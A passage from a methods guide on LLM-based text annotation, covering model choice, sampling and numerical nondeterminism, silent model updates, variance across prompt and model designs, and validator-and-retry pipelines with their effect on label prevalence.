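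Hosted models are easier to use because they need no special hardware, require little technical skill and come with good documentation. They may also perform better, but the published comparisons show no consistent advantage on annotation. Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong open models such as GPT-OSS-120B could replace GPT-4o on most of their tasks. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that open models of 20 to 40 billion parameters often performed strongly, and that larger ones frequently did no better on a specific task.

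Newer hosted models have overtaken GPT-4o and the ChatGPT version used in the earlier study, so these comparisons don't show how an open model compares with the best current hosted model. The difference may matter most with a long codebook for a difficult concept, because small models made poorer use of long instructions in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest adding a current hosted model to the comparison if money remains, which would show how the models compare on the researcher's own task.

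A strict rule in favour of open weights could also make some replications harder. A researcher who can pay for access can rerun a hosted pipeline in an afternoon, while a 70-billion-parameter model requires a powerful graphics processor (GPU) and someone who can set it up. Finding that person is a bigger obstacle than the money, since Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the rent for a suitable GPU at about $0.50 to $1.50 an hour.

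Researchers can also rent access to an open model. The examples in *Reproducibility and cost*, a guide to the LLMR package for the statistics language R, use the open model gpt-oss-20b on the servers of the company Groq. If the service closes, anyone can still download the same weights. But while researchers use the service, Groq controls the software and may use quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and can change some labels. Two services running the same open model may therefore return different answers.

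If an open model performs about as well as a hosted one on the researcher's own test sample, the open model is the better choice because the researcher can keep a permanent copy of it. A hosted model can still be worth using if it is clearly better, since there is little value in keeping a model that labels poorly.

### How sampling changes a label

Even with the prompt and model fixed, two runs can give different labels. The most familiar reason is that the software usually draws the model's answer at random. For every possible next token $i$, the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

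$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature enlarges the differences between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. For the goal about geography reading, suppose the model's score is 2.0 for the token "1" and 1.0 for the token "2", with all other tokens negligible.

| Temperature | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Chance that two runs agree |
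|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 60.7% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

The last column is the chance that both runs produce "1" plus the chance that both produce "2". The formula does not work at a temperature of 0, so at that setting the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

The same temperature affects some texts much more than others. If the two scores were 8 points apart instead of 1, two runs at temperature 1.0 would agree more than 99.9% of the time. Sampling therefore mostly changes the labels of borderline texts. A dataset with few borderline texts can look very reliable at a temperature that would make the labels of a harder dataset unstable.

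Two other common settings limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90% (a top-p of 0.9). At that setting, the table's bottom row would no longer vary, because "1" alone has a probability above 90%. In McLaren and colleagues' study, Ollama used a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9 when a model's documentation specified none of these settings.

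A seed makes the random draws repeatable only if the probabilities are the same in both runs. Researchers cannot make sampling less random on the 2026 models that rejected the temperature setting in Verma's tests. Advice to "use temperature 0" is useless for these models, and the only way to learn how much their labels vary is to label the same texts again.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but hosted models can still return different answers to the same request because of how computers add numbers.

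Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1230, 3.4 and 3.4. If it starts with the large number, 1230 + 3.4 = 1233.4, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 3.4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 6.8, and 1230 + 6.8 = 1236.8, which it rounds to 1240. Real machines keep more digits in most steps, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, demonstrates the effect with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in random orders produced 102 different totals.

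The operations that a language model uses to produce text generally add their numbers in a fixed order, as long as the server is processing the same set of requests. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this order mostly does not depend on which pieces of a sum the GPU finishes first, although that is a common explanation for why the order changes between runs. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

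A shared server saves time by processing requests from several users together in a batch, and the set of requests in a batch changes. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's processing units can compute a whole sum. When it is small, some units would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several units and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The same student goal may therefore be processed with slightly different arithmetic at a quiet hour than at a busy one. Users cannot see or control the batch size, and Thinking Machines Lab considers its variation the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0.

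To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

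The figure of 80 different answers would overstate the problem for most annotation, because a label is usually one or two tokens long and rounding can change it only when two labels have almost equal scores. Many differences between long answers are also harmless, such as the two correct descriptions of Feynman's birthplace.

The risk of getting a different label on a rerun grows when the model writes out its reasoning first, since each extra token is another point where the text can diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents this for reasoning models, where tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change the accuracy. Changes in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU type all had such effects.

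The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The batch-invariant software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Taking 60% longer matters little for a research project that labels its texts once or twice.

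Researchers can now use the method in SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on the lab's work to offer deterministic output at higher speed.

Even with batch invariance, the GPU and software version have to stay the same, because changing either can change the result. Annotation pipelines also send the same codebook with every text, and a server may store its calculations for that part and reuse them. The software must add numbers in the same order with and without the stored part. Otherwise, the first text could go through different arithmetic from the rest.

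A researcher with a local model can avoid much of the problem more simply by sending the texts one at a time, or always in the same batches, on one machine with unchanged software. Users of a hosted model have neither option unless the provider offers it.

### Running the same configuration several times

When exact repetition is impossible, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose checking whether a replication finds a similar range of results. They treat each run as one draw from the range of possible results. The researcher runs the same configuration several times and reports the average and spread of its performance, the share of texts whose labels change, and the spread of the regression coefficients. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, for example two standard deviations from the original average.

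Their own results show how narrow such margins can be. In three runs of Gemma 4 on a task about political advertising, F1 was 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. The average is 0.5132 and the standard deviation about 0.001, so the margin runs from roughly 0.511 to 0.515. A replication on another GPU with an F1 of 0.509 would fail, even though the difference is too small to matter. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. It makes more sense to base the margin on how large a change would have to be to affect the study's conclusion.

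Labels can also change from run to run while F1 stays stable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that even a few such changes can move a regression coefficient if they affect influential observations, such as the only speeches from a small party. They therefore recommend rerunning the regression on each set of labels.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can also make a label more stable. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, a single run at temperature 1.0 gives "1" 73% of the time, and two single runs agree 61% of the time. A majority of five runs gives "1" about 88% of the time, and two such majorities agree 78% of the time. If the correct label is "2", the majority vote gives the wrong label more often than a single run does.

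Five runs cost five times as much as one, so it is sensible to test repeated runs on a few hundred texts first. If hardly any labels change, one run of the full collection is enough. If many change, taking the majority label from several runs may help, and the individual votes are worth keeping. A text with a 3–2 split is a better candidate for human checking than one with a 5–0 split, though unanimous votes can also be wrong.

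### Models that change behind a fixed name

With a hosted service, whether the model stays the same depends on what the name in the request refers to. Some names identify a snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a newer model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names containing "latest", such as GPT-5.5-chat-latest. The models behind undated names without that word, like most of the names Verma used, can change too.

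In a 2024 study that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe in detail, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months with the same named models and with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The hosted models' results varied more from round to round than the crowd workers' did, enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. Results from a copy of Llama on the researchers' own computer varied less than the crowd workers' did.

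Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this diagnosis but object that the study counted differences between several models while using only one pool of human workers. A fairer test would compare several models with several pools, such as student assistants from different universities, and the human results might then look less stable. This objection does not affect the contrast between the hosted models and the local copy of Llama, which is the more useful result for someone choosing a model.

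A silent change can do particular harm in the middle of a project. Suppose a researcher labels 30 years of speeches in chronological order over two weeks, and the provider updates the model after the first week. The old model labels 20% of speeches populist, and the new one would label 26% of the same speeches populist. The data will show a sudden rise in populism 15 years into the period, even if its true level stayed constant. Labelling the speeches in random order prevents this, because which model labels a speech no longer depends on the speech's date, though the update still adds noise.

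Researchers can detect such changes with a fixed set of check texts. They label, say, 200 texts twice in a row to learn how many labels change by chance, then label them again at the middle and end of the project. If 6 labels change between the first two runs and 30 change two weeks later, ordinary run-to-run variation does not explain the increase. The cause could be a new model or new software on the provider's servers, but the check cannot show which.

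A snapshot protects against model changes only while the provider keeps it available. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an open-weight backup while the hosted model still works. Both models label the same sample, and a statistical test checks whether their agreement with human labels is equivalent. Cheng and colleagues typically use samples of 100 to 200 texts, which leaves considerable uncertainty. At 80% accuracy on 150 texts, each model's standard error is about 3 percentage points. Researchers should also compare the two models' labels directly and rerun their main analysis with the backup's labels on the shared sample.

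*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a study of environmental positions in manifestos for the 2024 European elections, combines several of these precautions. It uses a panel of models, each fixed to a dated version, and gives them all the same prompts and input. If one model is withdrawn, the others are still available for comparison. Disagreement between the models also helps identify manifestos whose labels are uncertain.

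### What to pin and what to archive

Pinning a part of the pipeline means fixing its exact version, so that a later run cannot use a different one unnoticed. The parts a researcher can pin depend on who runs the model.

| | Hosted model | Open model on the researcher's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot, if there is one, and the name that the service returns | Exact weight files, with a checksum to confirm that a later copy is identical |
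| Numerical precision | Usually unknown | Quantisation method and level |
| Settings | Temperature, top-k, top-p and seed, or a note that the service rejected them | The same, including defaults |
| Computing environment | Provider, date and time of each call | GPU type and number, software versions, batch size |
| Backup | Open model tested on the same sample | A second stored copy of the weights |

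A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Saving the weight files is safer than saving a download link, because the link may later lead to a revised version or stop working.

The archive should contain the prompts, the complete replies and labels from every run, including repeats, and the code that extracted the labels. Software can collect most of this automatically. LLMR, for example, has a command that starts a log of every call in a session.

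Another researcher who has these records but no access to the model can extract the labels again, correct a mistake in the code that read them, have people check a sample, and rerun the regression. They cannot find out whether the model would give the same labels today, test a reworded prompt, or label a new year of speeches in the same way. They also have to trust that the stored replies came from the named model with the stated prompt.

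Stored replies can make a model's labels look more reliable than they are. Many programs save the model's answers in a cache and reuse them when the same request comes up again, to avoid paying for it twice. A rerun of the code will then reproduce every label, even if the model would give different labels when asked again. Anyone measuring reliability has to switch the cache off first.

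## Measuring how far reasonable design choices move the result

After choosing a codebook and a model, a researcher must still decide how many texts to send per call, whether to ask for several labels at once, and in what order to list the categories. Varying one of these settings with a single model shows whether it matters for that model, but not whether it matters as much as the choice of model or has the same effect on other models. Researchers test this with a crossed experiment, in which they label the same texts with every combination of models and settings.

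### Splitting the variance

Suppose two models label the same speeches under two task designs, and these are the shares they label populist.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 26% | 23% |
| Model B | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Switching designs moves the estimate by 6 points for either model, up for A and down for B, which statisticians call an interaction. The bottom row doesn't show this because the two changes cancel out, so both designs average 25%.

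Reiter and colleagues write the share that model $m$ finds with design $d$ in run $r$ as

$$\hat{p}_{mdr} = \mu + \eta_m + \delta_d + \zeta_{md} + \epsilon_{mdr}.$$

- $\mu$ is the overall average, here 25%.
- $\eta_m$ is the model's distance from that average, −2 points for A and +2 for B.
- $\delta_d$ is the same for the design, here 0 for both.
- $\zeta_{md}$ is the interaction, or what remains for a particular pair. For model A with design 1 it is −3, because 25 − 2 + 0 − 3 = 20.
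- $\epsilon_{mdr}$ is the difference between one run and the average for that model and design.

This random-effects model treats the tested language models and designs as draws from a larger set that researchers might have used, and it estimates how much each term varies. The lme4 package for R fits it in one line: `lmer(share ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|design) + (1|model:design))`.

The experiment needs repeated runs because a single run per pair can't separate the interaction from run-to-run noise. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) had 16 models rate classroom transcripts with three prompting strategies. It collected one rating per combination, so it could report the highest-order interaction and the noise only as a single sum.

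### Seven models, twelve designs

Reiter and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied three things. The model gave both labels in one call, with either offensive language or hate speech first, or gave each label in a separate call. It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and it either did or didn't have to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times at temperature 1, which produced about 756,000 labels per concept.

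Median kappa fell from 0.91 between runs to 0.76 between designs, and the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. The next table gives the standard deviation that each source of variation adds, in percentage points, and the half-width of a 95% interval that includes that source and all those above it.

| Source | Offensive: SD | Offensive: half-width | Hate: SD | Hate: half-width |
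|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| Runs | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| Design, including its interaction with the model | 5.60 | 11.1 | 5.72 | 11.4 |
| Model | 3.25 | 12.8 | 6.93 | 17.7 |

Variances add, so the total variance for offensive language is 0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25² = 42.6. The standard error is the square root of this, 6.5, which gives a 95% interval of ±12.8 points. A researcher who reported only the sampling error would give an interval of ±1.5 points.

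Labelling 100 times as many tweets would shrink the half-width only from 12.8 to about 12.7 points. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Messing computed 95% intervals from one model and one prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over three models and five prompts. They contained it only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the average for that one model and prompt.

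The 12.8-point figure applies to a researcher who picks one model and one design at random from this pool. It doesn't measure how far the results are from the truth, since all 84 combinations could err in the same direction.

### Human labels depend on the design too

The tweets came from an earlier experiment with human labellers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 online workers to five versions of a task that asked whether each tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech. One version showed both questions on a single screen. The other four put them on separate screens and varied which question came first and whether workers answered both questions about each tweet in turn or one question about all the tweets before the other. Depending on the version, workers labelled between 51.6% and 59.0% of tweets as offensive and between 26.8%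 and 33.5% as hate speech.

The standard deviation of the human estimates over the five versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Nobody had asked the workers for confidence scores, so Reiter and colleagues compared these figures with those from the six model designs that didn't ask for them either, which were 4.6 and 5.1 points. The human estimates therefore varied about 70% as much as the model estimates for offensive language and about half as much for hate speech.

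This comparison somewhat favours people. Each human estimate averages over roughly 180 workers, whose individual reactions to the screen layout partly cancel out, while each model estimate comes from one model.

The same design change can also shift people's and models' labels in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that models labelled offensive by 2.7 points. Pretesting a task on student assistants can reveal a confusing question, but it can't predict how the layout will affect a model's labels.

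### Batches, joint questions and category order

Batching saves money because the model processes the instructions once for many texts. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, batches of six cut costs by about 76% but also lowered the estimated share of offensive tweets by 5.9 percentage points on average.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about batching in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They gave eight models 3,962 tweets with expert labels, in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the models, accuracy at 100 tweets per call was within 2 points of accuracy at one per call. The other two, both small OpenAI models, lost 27 to 36 points with very large batches. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had two older models sort the titles of US congressional bills by topic. Some larger batch size was more accurate than one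 title per call in more than half of the prompt versions.

Both studies measure accuracy, which can stay the same while individual labels change. Pipal and colleagues also shuffled the tweets once and kept that order, so they couldn't see whether the surrounding tweets affect a tweet's label. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested this with five open models that judged harmfulness, graded answers or assigned star ratings. Dividing the same items into different batches changed 16% to 39% of the labels, depending on the model and task. Rewording the instruction changed 6% to 17%. At least two of the five models are small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in the best current models.

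Researchers who label texts in batches should therefore reshuffle the texts between repeated runs. If the batches stay fixed, as they did for Reiter and colleagues, each text keeps the same neighbours and the runs will agree more than they should.

Asking for several labels in one call can also change the results. Pipal and colleagues found that asking for up to ten variables per call lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for seven of the eight models. But in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models score a venture description on ten criteria from 0 to 100. Many scores changed when one prompt asked for all ten. Most of the shifts were below 10 points, and the largest, for GPT-4o, was about 15. Changing the order of the criteria also changed some scores. The experiment used only one description, so it can't establish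 how large such shifts usually are.

The order of the categories affects the labels even from strong models. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale. They then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". At temperature 0, this changed between 8.5% of the labels (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Wang and colleagues attribute all of these changes to the numbering, but hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0.

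The second test is more convincing because it includes repeated runs, at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave identical labels in two runs of the same prompt, but changed 10.5% of them when the numbering was reversed. For six of the ten models, reversing the numbering changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt did. For the other four, repeating the prompt alone changed 7.5% to 16% of labels, so any effect of the numbering was hard to distinguish from noise.

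Design choices may change labels most often in rare categories. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers into three types of contribution. Reordering the options or inverting the question changed about 5% to 25% of the labels. The rarest type, with 62 papers, generally had the highest rate of change, so an overall rate can understate how often labels change for researchers studying that type.

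### Do weak models and poor designs inflate the spread?

The 12.8-point figure may be less relevant to a researcher who has tested several models and chosen a good one. The pool of seven includes Llama 3.1 8B, whose average kappa between identical runs was only 0.46. Batching lowered the share of tweets that Llama labelled offensive by 20 points, compared with 0.1 points for GPT-5.4.

Reiter and colleagues publish the effect of each design choice on each model. In a rough calculation that simply adds these effects, Llama 3.1 8B accounts for about two-thirds of the design variance for offensive language and half of it for hate speech. Without that model, the standard deviation between designs would fall from about 5 points to about 3 for offensive language and 4 for hate speech. With GPT-5.4 alone, it would be about 1.5 points for offensive language and 2 for hate speech.

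Even in the best case, though, design choices move the result by two to three times the sampling error. Batching raised GPT-5.4's estimate of hate speech by about a fifth, from 17.0% to 20.6%, and about one tweet in seven had a different label between designs. Without Llama 3.1 8B, agreement still falls by almost as much, from a median kappa of 0.92 between runs to 0.78 between designs.

Including a poor design can distort the estimated effect of design choices far more than including a weak model. Messing tested prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that differences between four prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including that prompt and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded it because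 nobody would knowingly use it.

Camuffo and colleagues report some of the largest shifts in this literature, saying that small choices moved annotations by 12 to 85 percentage points. The 85-point shift came from asking the model to judge a business plan's chances from the viewpoint of an environmental activist instead of the plan's founder, which arguably changes the question. Most rewordings that kept the meaning moved the result by less than 30 points, in a test that used one pair of business plans.

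Li's regression of citations on contribution type shows the same pattern. With labels from the 70-billion-parameter model, papers that introduced a technique had significantly fewer citations than papers with new findings (coefficient −0.446). The coefficient was close to zero (−0.071) when the prompt asked what a paper's main contribution was not, which is a useful stress test but an odd way to label papers. When Li only changed the order of the options, the coefficient stayed between −0.268 and −0.396, and one of the four results was no longer significant at the 5% level.

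Social scientists have had this argument about multiverse analysis, which means running a statistical analysis in every defensible way and reporting all the results. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known examples and traced one notorious case of instability to specifications that no stated causal assumption supported. It recommends including only analyses that someone is prepared to defend. For annotation, this means that researchers should include a configuration only if they would have been willing to publish with it, and should decide this before seeing its estimates. Poor accuracy on a test sample is a good reason to exclude a model, but an unusual prevalence estimate is not, because it may be correct.

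The objection is weakest when the choice is between good models. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers pick them deliberately, which means the results apply only to the chosen models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, allows either treatment but notes that fixing the models narrows the claim to the labels produced by this particular panel of models. Someone who writes "17% of the tweets are hate speech" is making a broader claim. If two models are equally accurate on the test sample but give 17% and 24%, the difference is part of the uncertainty about the share of tweets that are hate speech, however carefully the researcher chose the first model.

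### A protocol from strategy research, and where to spend the calls

Camuffo and colleagues turn these concerns into a protocol for studies of business strategy. It sorts the sources of variation into five groups: an unclear concept, the prompt and its layout, the model's preferences, the extraction of the label, and how the pipeline combines answers. Researchers set three numbers in advance: $P$ prompts with the same meaning, $S$ repeated runs of each, and $M$ models from different families. For a single categorical label, the minimum is 3 prompts, 10 runs of each and 1 model. The protocol recommends 3 to 5 prompts, 20 runs of each and 2 models, or 120 to 200 calls per text.

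The pipeline then takes the majority label across runs, then across prompts, then across models. If kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4, researchers should have people label the texts or revise the design. If kappa is between 0.4 and 0.6, they should replace the simple majority across models with a method that gives more weight to the models it estimates to be more reliable.

Fixing the thresholds and the combination rule in advance is sound, because it stops researchers from trying prompts until they like the result. The budget is harder to defend, since it spends most of the calls on repeated runs, the smallest source of variance in the experiment by Reiter and colleagues. Kishore gives the formula for planning this. When a text's score is the average over $n_p$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, the variance of the errors that change how texts rank is

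$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{tp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tpm}}{n_p n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_p n_m n_r}.$$

The first term covers differences in how prompts rank the texts, the second covers differences in how models rank them, and the third covers differences specific to particular pairs of prompt and model. Extra runs shrink only the last term. A generalizability coefficient gives the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between texts rather than these errors. In Kishore's example with simulated data, the coefficient is 0.74 for a single call, 0.78 for five runs of one configuration, and 0.88 for only four calls that combine two prompts with two models.

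Messing's results with real models support the same conclusion. Three models judged whether chatbot answers were safe, and differences between the models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three models cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single configuration. Using five prompts, three models and eight runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single configuration. The protocol's minimum of 30 calls per text would also cover five prompts, three models and two runs.

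### An audit for a few dollars

Few projects can afford 30 calls for every text, but a pilot sample is enough to find out how sensitive the estimate is. Reiter and colleagues suggest comparing at least two defensible designs on the same texts with the same model, and then repeating the comparison with the other candidate models. A slightly larger version might look like this:

1. Draw 500 texts at random and write down which configuration will produce the main result.
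2. Choose a second model that did about as well on the test sample.
3. Choose two alternative designs that keep every rule in the codebook. Good candidates are a different batch size, separate instead of joint questions, and a reversed list of categories. Kishore advises having two experts confirm that the versions ask for the same thing.
4. Run all six combinations twice, with newly shuffled batches if there are any.
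5. Compute the estimate that matters to the study for each combination, and count how many labels change between runs, designs and models.

This takes at most 6,000 calls. They would cost around $8 in total with instructions of about 500 tokens, at the price Reiter and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4. Including a long codebook in the instructions would cost several times as much.

Five hundred texts are enough to detect sizeable shifts, because every configuration labels the same texts. If a new design changes 8% of the labels from no to yes and 2% from yes to no, the estimated prevalence rises by 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

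Suppose the audit gives these shares of populist speeches, averaged over the two runs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One speech per call (planned) | 20% | 23% |
| Batches of ten | 17% | 24% |
| Reversed categories | 21% | 22% |

The researcher could then write: "The planned configuration labelled 20% of speeches populist. Across six configurations (two models, three designs), the share ranged from 17% to 24%. Repeated runs differed by at most 1 point." The report of the range should include the number of configurations, because a range tends to widen as researchers add more. The full table should go in the appendix so readers can exclude any configuration they consider unreasonable.

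Two models and three designs are too few to estimate the variance components reliably. Kishore's simulation had three models, and the 95% interval for the variance between them ran from 0.020 to 4.136, around an estimate of 0.077. Reporting all six values is therefore better than converting them into a margin of error.

If the study compares groups, the audit should compute the difference between them under each configuration, because the overall prevalence doesn't show whether that difference has changed. A configuration that adds 3 percentage points to every party's share of populist speeches leaves the gaps between parties unchanged, but one that adds 3 points only for a party that makes long speeches changes the gap between that party and the others.

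## Automatic rejection and retry

The shares in an audit like this one are calculated only from the answers that the pipeline accepted. If answers with one label fail the checks more often than answers with another, rejecting and retrying them changes how common each label is in the final data. A reader cannot detect this change from the final data alone.

### What a validator can check

Suppose a model labels speeches as populist ("yes") or not ("no"). For each speech, it returns the label, a short explanation and, if the label is "yes", a supporting quotation. It writes these as JSON, a text format with named fields. A program can check several things about this output without knowing the correct label.

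| Check | An answer that fails |
|---|---|
| The program can parse the output | A sentence of introduction before the JSON |
| The label is on the list | "partly" |
| The text is short enough | An explanation of 270 characters when the limit is 250 |
| The fields are consistent | "no" together with a quotation of populist language |
| The quotation is in the source | Words that the speech does not contain |

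Searching the source text for the model's quotation comes closest to testing the label's content. Hellwig, Kruschwitz and colleagues (2025) used such a check in *Do we still need Human Annotators?*, where Google's Gemma 2 27B extracted opinions from customer reviews. For each opinion, the model had to give the thing judged, its category, the tone, and the words expressing the opinion. The validator accepted an answer only if the phrases given for the thing judged and the opinion both appeared verbatim in the sentence. The tool by Tichý and colleagues requires the model to repeat the word it is labelling, which catches well-formed answers about the wrong word.

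*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gives a strong reason to ask for quotations. It found that models follow what a text states explicitly, but when the text doesn't mention an attribute, they fill it in from what they learned in training about the person named. For example, a model might record a politician's party although the speech never mentions it. The party may well be correct, so checking it against outside facts won't expose the problem, and neither will a comparison with human coders who have the same background knowledge. The dataset would still be unsuitable for studying what speeches reveal about their speakers. Requiring a quotation makes it harder for the model to fill in attributes this way, but a program can confirm only that the quoted words occur in the speech, so the model could pass by quoting the politician's name as evidence for the party.

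Exact matching also rejects some genuine quotations, because models tidy up spelling, spaces and quotation marks as they copy. Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, used a model to find personal data in web traffic. With one of their label sets, F1 was 0.944 when the extracted text had to match the reference exactly and 0.978 when they allowed small deviations. In a collection of scanned newspapers, exact matching would probably reject more quotations from older issues, where the scans contain more misread characters. Standardising spaces and punctuation in both the quotation and the source before comparing them avoids some of these rejections.

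Other rules can reject faithful answers too. Verma required identifiers to start with a letter, and a GPT-5.6 model failed this check by turning a street address into "888_7th_avenue". The rule is more likely to reject answers with names that begin with a number, so the rejected answers are not a random sample.

### What to do with a rejected answer

The response that takes the least computation is repair, in which the program itself fixes the form of the answer. For example, models often put JSON inside a code fence, a pair of marker lines used to display text as code, and the program can remove the fence without changing the label.

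Mapping an invalid label to the nearest valid one is riskier. Cory and Küpper's program converts the invalid label and each valid label to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the valid label with the most similar list. This correctly turns "Date of Birth" into "Date of birth". If no valid label is similar enough, the program discards the answer or queries the model again. The threshold matters because a program can match labels with opposite meanings. For example, a simple search for "offensive" will also find it in "not offensive". Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, avoided a similar error by searching for the longest label first, so that "very positive" would not count as "positive".

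The pipeline can also retry, either with all the options or with a short list of candidates. A short list is useful when the full list is too long for a prompt, but if the correct label is missing from it, the model can only choose a wrong one or fail again.

When all attempts fail, the pipeline has to leave the text without a label or fill in a default. Some pipelines also have a second model review accepted answers, but this review is a judgement about content and needs its own evidence.

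### What a retry loop repairs

Verma's October 2026 study shows how much work a retry loop can hide. Each run had three steps: the model identified the people and things in one question, collected facts about them, and wrote an answer with a confidence score. Many annotation pipelines use the same loop, although the task in this study was not annotation. The main analysis covers 3,997 attempts by nine models.

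The first-attempt validity rate, the share of outputs that passed before any retry, was 75.7% (2,192 of 2,896), yet 97.4% of runs (948 of 973) finished all three steps. Reporting only the completion rate would hide that about a quarter of the first answers failed.

One model caused most of the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around each of its 475 first answers, despite an instruction in the prompt not to, and the validator rejected them all. The other eight models together passed on about 90% of first attempts.

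When Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced answers, only 48.0% passed. The rest broke another rule, usually a length limit. The original validator had not checked that rule because it could not parse the JSON inside the fence. As a result, 32.2% of the retry messages (354 of 1,101) reported only a parsing error when the answer also broke another rule.

Some runs may have lost their result because of this. Haiku 4.5 used all four attempts on 24 steps, and each of these steps ended with a text over its length limit. The first answer was already over the same limit, but in 23 of the 24 cases only one retry message mentioned it. Verma suggests removing the fence first and then telling the model about every violation, but did not test whether this helps.

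Length limits that are too strict can also cause rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because a text was too long. In eight cases, notes limited to 250 characters had between 251 and 315. Verma checked the same stored answers against looser limits, and all 18 passed, which lowered the failure rate from 15.7% to 5.6%.

In an annotation pipeline, an explanation that is 20 characters too long can cause the program to discard the accompanying label and draw a new one, even if the analysis never uses the explanation. Cutting the explanation to length or dropping the limit is better than retrying.

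Verma tested only the form of the answers, not whether they were correct, so the completion rate does not measure the quality of their content.

### How retries change the share of a label

The effect on prevalence follows from a short calculation. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model proposes label $k$ for a text, and $v_k$ the probability that an answer with this label passes the validator. One attempt produces an accepted label $k$ with probability $p_k v_k$. It fails with probability

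$$F = 1 - \sum_j p_j v_j.$$

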